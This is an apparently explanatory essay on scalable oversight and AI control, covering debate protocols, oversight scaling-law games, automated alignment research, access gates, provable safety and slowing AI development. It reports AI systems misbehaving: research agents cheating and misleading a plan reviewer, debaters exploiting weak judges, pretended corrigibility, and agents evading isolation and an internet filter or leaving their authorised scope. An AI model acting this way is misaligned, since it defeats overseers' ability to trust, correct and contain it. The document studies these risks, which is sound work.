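With a trillion numbers, the same debate would take about 40 steps, and the judge would still only add pairs of figures and test one number at the end. Irving and colleagues show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can settle any PSPACE question this way. A judge who examines an answer and its explanation without an opponent can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. In a small experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits, and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels.

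A single prover is enough to reach PSPACE, but the usual proof of this turns the question into algebra, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false when a computation can consult a black box, such as a person whose verdicts follow no known rule. Adding a second, competing debater restores much of the lost power, because the opponent finds the disputed step and the judge needs to rule only on that.

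Isolation can strengthen debate too. An extension called cross-examination lets one debater question a copy of the other that hasn't seen the rest of the exchange. In theory this raises the power of debate to NEXP, just as a second isolated prover does, but cross-examination would stop working if the copies could communicate.

### Arguments nobody can untangle

The original theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. An honest debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob has to attack one of them. If he can't tell which is false, he will attack a true claim 999 times in 1,000, and the judge will side with Alice. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and they encountered it in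 early experiments around 2020.

In doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023, one debater, Alice, writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. The other, Bob, points to the step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. If a lawyer could judge one step a minute, reading a legal analysis of 100,000 steps would take her about 42 working weeks, but checking the disputed step would take a minute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task. The honest debater doesn't need much more computation than the task requires, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

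In return, someone has to write a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. For a large program, this would mean explaining why each piece of the code works. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement by changing Bob's task. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each a probability. Alice then chooses a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

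Bob therefore no longer has to find the mistake. He can give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. If errors are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 37%. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, and she loses.

The same tactic can defeat an honest Alice whose 1,000 claims are all true, because lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point makes her conclusion doubtful. The method therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion much. A case for a program's safety that rests on many overlapping tests could be stable, but a long argument in which every step must be true usually isn't. When a claim has no stable argument, the method rejects it even if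 it is true. This errs on the side of safety, but the overseer loses some good answers. The paper's July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### What the theorems ask of human judges

All these results hold even if the judge makes random mistakes, because the debate can be repeated and decided by majority vote. If a judge is right 60% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of 101 verdicts will be right about 98% of the time. But if her errors come from a mistaken belief, she may make the same one every time. A debater could learn which false statements convince her and keep using them. Irving and colleagues listed this among their reasons to worry, and suggested using several judges or training people to judge better.

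The theorems for prover-estimator debate also cover only questions for which the correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that people could check, however long. Many questions that matter to an overseer may have no such proof. For example, whether a new economic policy will leave people better off in 50 years depends on many weak considerations, and experts often can't write down how they weigh them. The judge of a debate about it may learn which side argues better but not which is right. If the best answer relies on a way of reasoning that people don't understand yet, a debater would first have to persuade the judge that the method is sound.

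Training must also produce debaters that play well. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. The first debater to start lying again then wins. The debaters also have to remain opponents and not strike the kind of bargain Yudkowsky describes.

### What experiments on debate have found

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. They recruited 507 non-experts as judges and grouped them so that about half of each group held a mistaken general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single copy argued for one statement,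 which was sometimes false.

| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but their accuracy was still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. The debate group also happened to start lower than the consultancy group, so the final nine-point gap between them may be a better measure of the benefit than the 16-point rise. Judgements made after a debate with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right more often, 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the total. An overseer could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for closer study.

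The results for AI judges are less favorable to plans to automate oversight. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 and significantly harmed the small Gemma model. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but that drop could have been due to chance. These judges already knew most of the right answers, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether they could check claims beyond their knowledge.

Panels of AI judges did better when they combined different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that discussed a case, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and adopted one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Letting overseers communicate can therefore make them less accurate when they are all alike.

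Debate seems to work better when the judge has something definite to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge got better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

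Rebuttals can matter more during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with a proposal alone, with a proposal and a critique, and with a proposal, a critique and a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn helped, and using all three nearly matched the accuracy that a normal judge achieved with only the proposal and critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. Carro and colleagues cite other researchers who found that debaters trained against a weaker judge also learned to exploit its mistakes.

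### Rating the overseer and the system

None of these experiments shows how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They made language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or resist the other, the Houdini. Each model gets one rating for each role. If E<sub>G</sub> is the Guard's rating and E<sub>H</sub> the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

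p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected a model's skill in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and level off once it played perfectly. The four games were Mafia, in which a group has to identify a hidden enemy; debate, with the judge as Guard; a contest in which one side hides a flaw in a program and the other tries to find it; and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company.

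For a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in debate, 10.0% in the programming contest and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. In all four games, the chance tends to fall as the system gets stronger.

These estimates already assume the best number of overseers in a chain. People use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then trust that model to oversee the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer.

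| Links in the chain | Guard's chance at each link | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are each less likely to fail, but each added step is another chance to fail. The chain helps in this game because the Guard has the advantage when both sides are equally able. If the Houdini had the advantage, even a small step would probably fail, and Engels and colleagues find that a single step would then be best.

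They also consider what happens if people have to repeat the process and one failure means losing control for good. The risk then builds up as it does in Yampolskiy's argument. With a 5% chance of failure each time and a new model every six months, the chance of still being in control would fall below half in just under seven years.

The low percentages are weak evidence about real oversight, because the researchers told the models to deceive, the games were simple, and the estimates for chains come from fitted lines and assume that the links fail independently. How skill changed with general ability may be more informative. In Mafia, debate and the escape game, general ability improved the Guards more than the Houdinis. The Houdinis gained more only in the programming contest, because stronger models more often wrote flaws that worked. Stronger models' working flaws were no harder to spot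 than those from weaker models. So greater ability doesn't always favour the side that is hiding something, and overseers may be able to choose tasks and rules that give them an advantage.

### AI help for overseers

A chain of overseers needs AI systems that can help make their successors safe. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, devised training methods and learned from one another's results on a shared forum. A separate program scored each trained model on tests whose questions the agents couldn't see.

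The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents didn't know about, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

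In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, so the trial covers only a very small step in a chain of increasingly capable models. According to the review in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), weak supervisors generally bring out only part of a strong model's ability.

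The study is good evidence that AI can take over much of the search for fixes when people already have a reliable way to score them. It provides little evidence about who would check the work when they don't. Chen and colleagues chose faults with established tests for this reason, and they note that an automated researcher could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement misses its errors. Some faults have no test yet because nobody has seen them.

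Even with tests, some agents cheated. A monitor that read all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' reasoning, flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but a few had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The monitor was itself built on Claude Opus 4.8, and the count leaves out any cheating it missed. To keep the work open to people as well, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing any results, and another monitor rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code.

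### When the system knows what its overseer cannot see

A system may also help its overseer by warning her about things she can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models a warehouse in which only the operator knows how much she values speed and safety, and only the robot knows whether a shelf is sound. The robot proposes a fast retrieval from the top shelf. It can go ahead or ask for a review, and if it asks, the operator can let it continue or stop it.

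For this operator, the retrieval is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. Stopping is worth 0, and asking costs 100. She puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30%, so she expects the retrieval to be worth

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49.

She would stop it only if she thought the chance was above about 34%. If she treats requests for review as routine, a request won't change her estimate, and she will let the robot continue. The robot can predict that asking would be wasted effort, so it goes ahead without asking. The load falls, although the robot knew about the bracket and both would have preferred to stop.

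If the robot and the operator both understand that it asks only when it has found a hazard, its request is all the information she needs, and she stops it. A bad bracket would cause a visible accident 90% of the time, so she could also learn from experience, but only after something had fallen.

Here the harm comes from too little communication between the machine and its overseer, and a faster channel wouldn't help unless the overseer had reason to take the message seriously. Approval fatigue makes her less likely to do so, because if every action comes with a request, she can't tell from the request alone that an action is risky.

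Tong assumes that the robot and the operator want the same outcome. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) describes AI control research as the study of how people can safely run a model that may not share their aims. If the robot in the warehouse wanted the load to fall, it could stay silent, and an operator who had learned to rely on its warnings would take that to mean the shelf was sound.

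## Safeguards that do not depend on reading everything

A warehouse operator who can't rely on a robot's warnings can still lock it out of the top shelf. The lock works regardless of what information the robot has or withholds, and nobody has to follow its reasoning. Several kinds of safeguard might let people control systems they can't follow, which forecasts of lost control usually assume is impossible. People might restrict what a system can reach, run only programs that come with a proof of safety, build systems without the goal of taking control, or develop AI slowly enough for safeguards to keep up.

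### Restricting access

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides an AI system's effect on the world into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C.

I stands for intelligence, K for knowledge relevant to the task, and C for access, meaning the actions the system can carry out with its permissions and tools. Each runs from 0 to 1. Luuk calls C "control", meaning the system's control over the world, not people's control over the system. The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers known recipes, and the third covers authority alone, such as that of a dictator of ordinary ability who inherits an army.

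The sum equals C(1 + K + IK). If K and C are both 1, cutting intelligence from 1 to 0 lowers competence from 3 to 2, while cutting access to 0 eliminates it. Access has this effect because Luuk put C into every term, so the result isn't evidence that access matters more. He calls the formula an accounting device and doesn't claim to have measured anything with it. The formula also leaves out how the three quantities affect each other. For example, an intelligent system might gain more access by persuading people or hacking.

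Luuk's better argument is that discovery takes time. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have discovered relativity without the centuries of observations and mathematics that came after him. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would start with the knowledge of its day and would have to wait for experiments when it needed new facts about the physical world. To cause a catastrophe within days or weeks, it would need to already have the necessary knowledge or get it quickly, and then use it to gain access just as fast. Luuk assumes the system would misuse what it gained, and asks whether the earlier steps could happen that fast.

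He explored this with a simulation in which an agent works through 100 hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others, mixed with up to 900 dead ends. With probability β the agent picks the most productive hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the available hypotheses would succeed, the chance that its next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r.

With r at 5%, a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) succeeds 90.5% of the time and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) 14.5% of the time, so the first makes progress about six times as fast. Intelligence reduces the number of wasted tests but doesn't shorten any test. Each test takes 100 times as long in the physical scenarios as in the digital ones. Some scenarios include ten gates, which are hypotheses the agent can test only after a long authorisation. A gated test takes 20 times as long as an ungated one in the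 digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no dead ends added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, little knowledge, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
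| Physical, little knowledge, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, little knowledge, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

If a laboratory test took a week, the superintelligent agent would need about ten weeks without gates and more than 18 with them. If a digital test took a minute, it would need about ten minutes without gates and 52 with them.

Luuk emphasises that gates in the digital scenario slow the superintelligent agent nearly fivefold and the ordinary one only 1.6-fold. But the ordinary agent loses more time in absolute terms (56 units against 41), and the superintelligent agent with gates still finishes well before the ordinary agent without them. Gates therefore delay the agents by an amount that depends on how long each approval takes. Slow human review helps here, because a committee that meets once a week can hold up even a very fast machine for a week.

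The speed-up in these scenarios can't exceed nine because Luuk set the two agents' values of β at 0.9 and 0.1. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one that picked almost entirely at random, the speed-up reached 82. The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how large a superintelligence's advantage would be.

Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real AI systems. It leaves out competition and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. It also fixes the length of a test, although a superintelligence might invent instruments that made later tests much faster. Its agents can't bypass a gate, but Luuk concedes that real systems might do so in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers, and act before anyone could respond. He therefore recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys or approval from several people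 through separate channels, so that one persuasive conversation is never enough to get past a gate.

Luuk accepts that restricting access would be futile, leaving only alignment, if every complex system had a flaw that led to critical authority and a superintelligence would always find it. But he argues that the superintelligence would also have to obtain the means to exploit the flaw and act before defenders noticed, and that whether it could do so depends on how people have built the particular system. That is reasonable, but operators can't assume that a restriction works just because they have imposed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and their operators had supposedly isolated them.

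### Normal technology and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but don't think capability has to bring power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people who fear superintelligence doubt that capable systems can be kept from gaining power, and try instead to make powerful systems well-meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining power.

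Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer methods from computer security and safety engineering. Least privilege gives each program only the access it needs for its task, which is far less drastic than sealing a system off. A circuit breaker stops operations when a measurement passes a set limit, and a fail-safe puts a faulty system into a harmless state. Designers can also make actions reversible. In nuclear reactors, narrow automatic tools handle events that are too fast for people, while people control the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying and controlling what AI does.

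Their optimism depends on a prediction that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI. They predict, for example, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI out-argued champion debaters. This casts some doubt on the prediction about persuasion, though the participants had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.

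*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sees no reason to think that humans are at the limit of forecasting or persuasion. An observer in 1980 would probably have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but people have since found better ones. The group accepts that restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they gain time. It compares relying on them against a much more capable adversary to using a good password to protect oneself from a national intelligence service. However good its computer security is, even the CIA has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies.

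Organisations may also fail to impose restrictions at all. A hospital, for example, can't apply least privilege to a tool it doesn't know its doctors are using. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that institutions still mostly use simple statistical tools for serious decisions, such as predicting who will commit another crime. The AI Futures Project answers that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a habit that spread largely without their institutions' involvement.

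In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an argument by the journalist Derek Thompson. He agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but thinks its emergent capabilities (abilities that nobody planned) make it different from earlier technologies. If he is right, least privilege becomes harder to apply, because nobody can tell what access is harmless without knowing what the system could do with it.

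### Programs that carry a proof

Any lock may have a flaw that its designers missed. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to exclude such flaws by mathematical proof, since no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Their programme has five steps:

1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the finished program must and must not do.
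3. An AI system turns what the network has learned into ordinary code and writes a proof that the code meets the specification.
4. A simple checker, which AI had no part in writing, goes through the proof.
5. Secure hardware runs the code only if the checker accepts the proof.

Finding a proof can take a huge search, but checking one is quick. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, has only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. If a proof that a program meets its specification passes the check, and the checker and hardware work, the program will do what the specification requires. This holds even if the AI system that wrote the proof is deceptive, reasons in ways nobody can read and exchanges latent states with a thousand other systems.

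AI makes the search more practical. If a proof has 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion) possible versions, and the prover can split it into two halves with 2<sup>20</sup> versions each, the prover has to try only about two million versions. In 2022 researchers at Meta used AI to prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and AI systems have since become much better at mathematics.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Like Melo and colleagues, they would build only programs that allow a proof. Turning what a network has learned into such a program is hard. A system able to write out all its own knowledge as code might have to be at least as capable as a human, so this method might become available only after the danger it is meant to prevent. Alternatively, a second AI system could study the first one's weights and extract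 the code. People have written a complete small operating system, seL4, together with proofs of its properties, but it took a huge effort. Tegmark and Omohundro would need AI to do such work quickly and on a far larger scale.

Under the proposal, the method would extend to machines. A DNA synthesiser would make a product only with a proof that it was safe, and AI chips would run a program only with a proof that it met the rules.

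### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only what is in its specification. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. Even if engineers had proved that the lock opened only for the correct code, it would still have opened for anyone who tried eight zeros.

Physical harm is much harder to specify than the behaviour of a lock. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that internal bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

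The essay argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A critical comment on the essay replies that supporters have narrower guarantees in mind, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This is a fair reply, and such a machine would be useful, but a list of known pathogens gives no protection against one that a superintelligence has just invented. The properties people can specify may therefore leave out the dangers they most need to exclude.

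Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow for some of this uncertainty. In their framework, a verifier checks a system against a safety specification and a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and where no proof is available the verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. If ε is the verified limit on the risk when the model is accurate and δ is the chance that the model omits something important, then

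P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the guarantee is hardly better than 1%, and improving the proof won't change that. An adversary would also search for whatever the model left out.

Yampolskiy quotes the view that nobody can reliably trace an agent's actions to their results without a complete physical model of the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that the difficulty is greatest for equipment designed without verification in mind. New machines built to be verified might therefore be easier. Verification seems most promising for locks, chips and operating systems, which people can describe completely. Secure versions of these would also make Luuk's gates harder to bypass. Even Aguirre allows that verified systems might offer a path to a controlled superintelligence, if people expanded the systems' abilities gradually.

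Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their programme the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They argue that if no proof of a machine's safety exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile superintelligence may find. But a proof may exist that nobody has found yet, and a system with no hostile aims would have no reason to look for a violation.

### Systems that accept correction

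Hinton considers the most urgent research question to be how to ensure that a superintelligence never wants to take control. He sees some hope because digital minds did not evolve, which he thinks should make them less susceptible to war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also argues that a capable system need not seek power. Resources and continued operation would help with many goals, but whether a system pursues them depends on its design and the constraints on it.

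Good motives would make unreadable messages much less dangerous, but people still wouldn't control a well-meaning system that resisted changes to its goals. A system that accepts correction is safer in this respect than one that merely has no wish to rule, because people can fix mistakes in its other goals later.

The main objection is that people must somehow find out whether a system really has such motives. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system only pretends to accept correction. They give it 50 tests, which a sincere system always passes and a pretender passes with probability q each time. If it passes them all, the chance that it is pretending becomes

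0.1q<sup>50</sup> / (0.1q<sup>50</sup> + 0.9).

With q = 0.9, the chance is about 0.06%. If the pretender recognises every test, q is 1 and the chance stays at 10%, however many tests the developers add. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an adversary can likewise fake any other evidence short of proof.

A model's motives may also be fragile. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if training weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it, prompts can still bring that behaviour out. People who have a model's weights can change it more directly. Someone modified an openly available chatbot to make "Chaos-GPT", whose goal was to destroy humanity.

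Developers have more evidence about a system than an employer has about a possible spy. They choose what the system learns, can test copies of it in thousands of situations, and can examine its latent states, although they can't yet interpret these reliably. Good motives would still protect people if the system found a way round its restrictions, and the restrictions would limit the damage if developers had misjudged its motives. Intelligence services vet their staff and limit what each person can access for the same reasons.

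### Choosing the pace

Secure hardware, proofs and better tests of motives all take time to develop, and companies could provide that time by advancing more slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could report problems a company would prefer to keep quiet and confirm the design figures that Redwood Research wants companies to disclose, though their presence alone doesn't slow a company down.

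Companies could also proceed only when the evidence supports it, by first writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In September 2026, OpenAI took up the idea of writing safety cases before training runs. Doing this before training matters because models can now act on real computers while still in training. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot.

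In a safety case for such a run, the developer might argue that the training computers have no connection to the internet, or that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm through one. Neither argument requires anyone to read all the agent's messages. But the developer has to make the case before the finished model exists, so much of the evidence has to come from earlier models. If the developer also judges its own case, commercial pressure may influence the decision.

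OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions show that a leading company may slow down even in a close race. But OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong, and it decides for itself when to resume.

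Other responses that month did less to slow anyone down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains why competition tends to erode voluntary restraint. Companies are competing to replace human labour and capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output. Governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage, and everyone involved believes they would be the best steward of the technology. A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its lead without much delaying the arrival of a dangerous system.

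Aguirre concludes that governments should impose hard caps on the computing power that companies may use to train AI systems and to run them. A cap on running them would limit their speed, and slower systems generally leave overseers more time to correct errors. Governments could enforce the caps partly through security features in AI chips, which only a handful of companies make. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable but lacks that combination.

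Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition. Races to cut safety costs were common in clothing factories, meatpacking and steamboats, and regulation ended them by making companies pay for poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from this argument, although military advantage is one of the main pressures Aguirre describes.

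These precedents also come from industries where regulators could learn from accidents and had authority over the companies. Countries racing each other have no common regulator, and a system that escaped control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Rival governments would therefore have to agree to Aguirre's caps. The small number of chipmakers would make such an agreement easier to verify, but it wouldn't give a government that expected to win the race much reason to sign.
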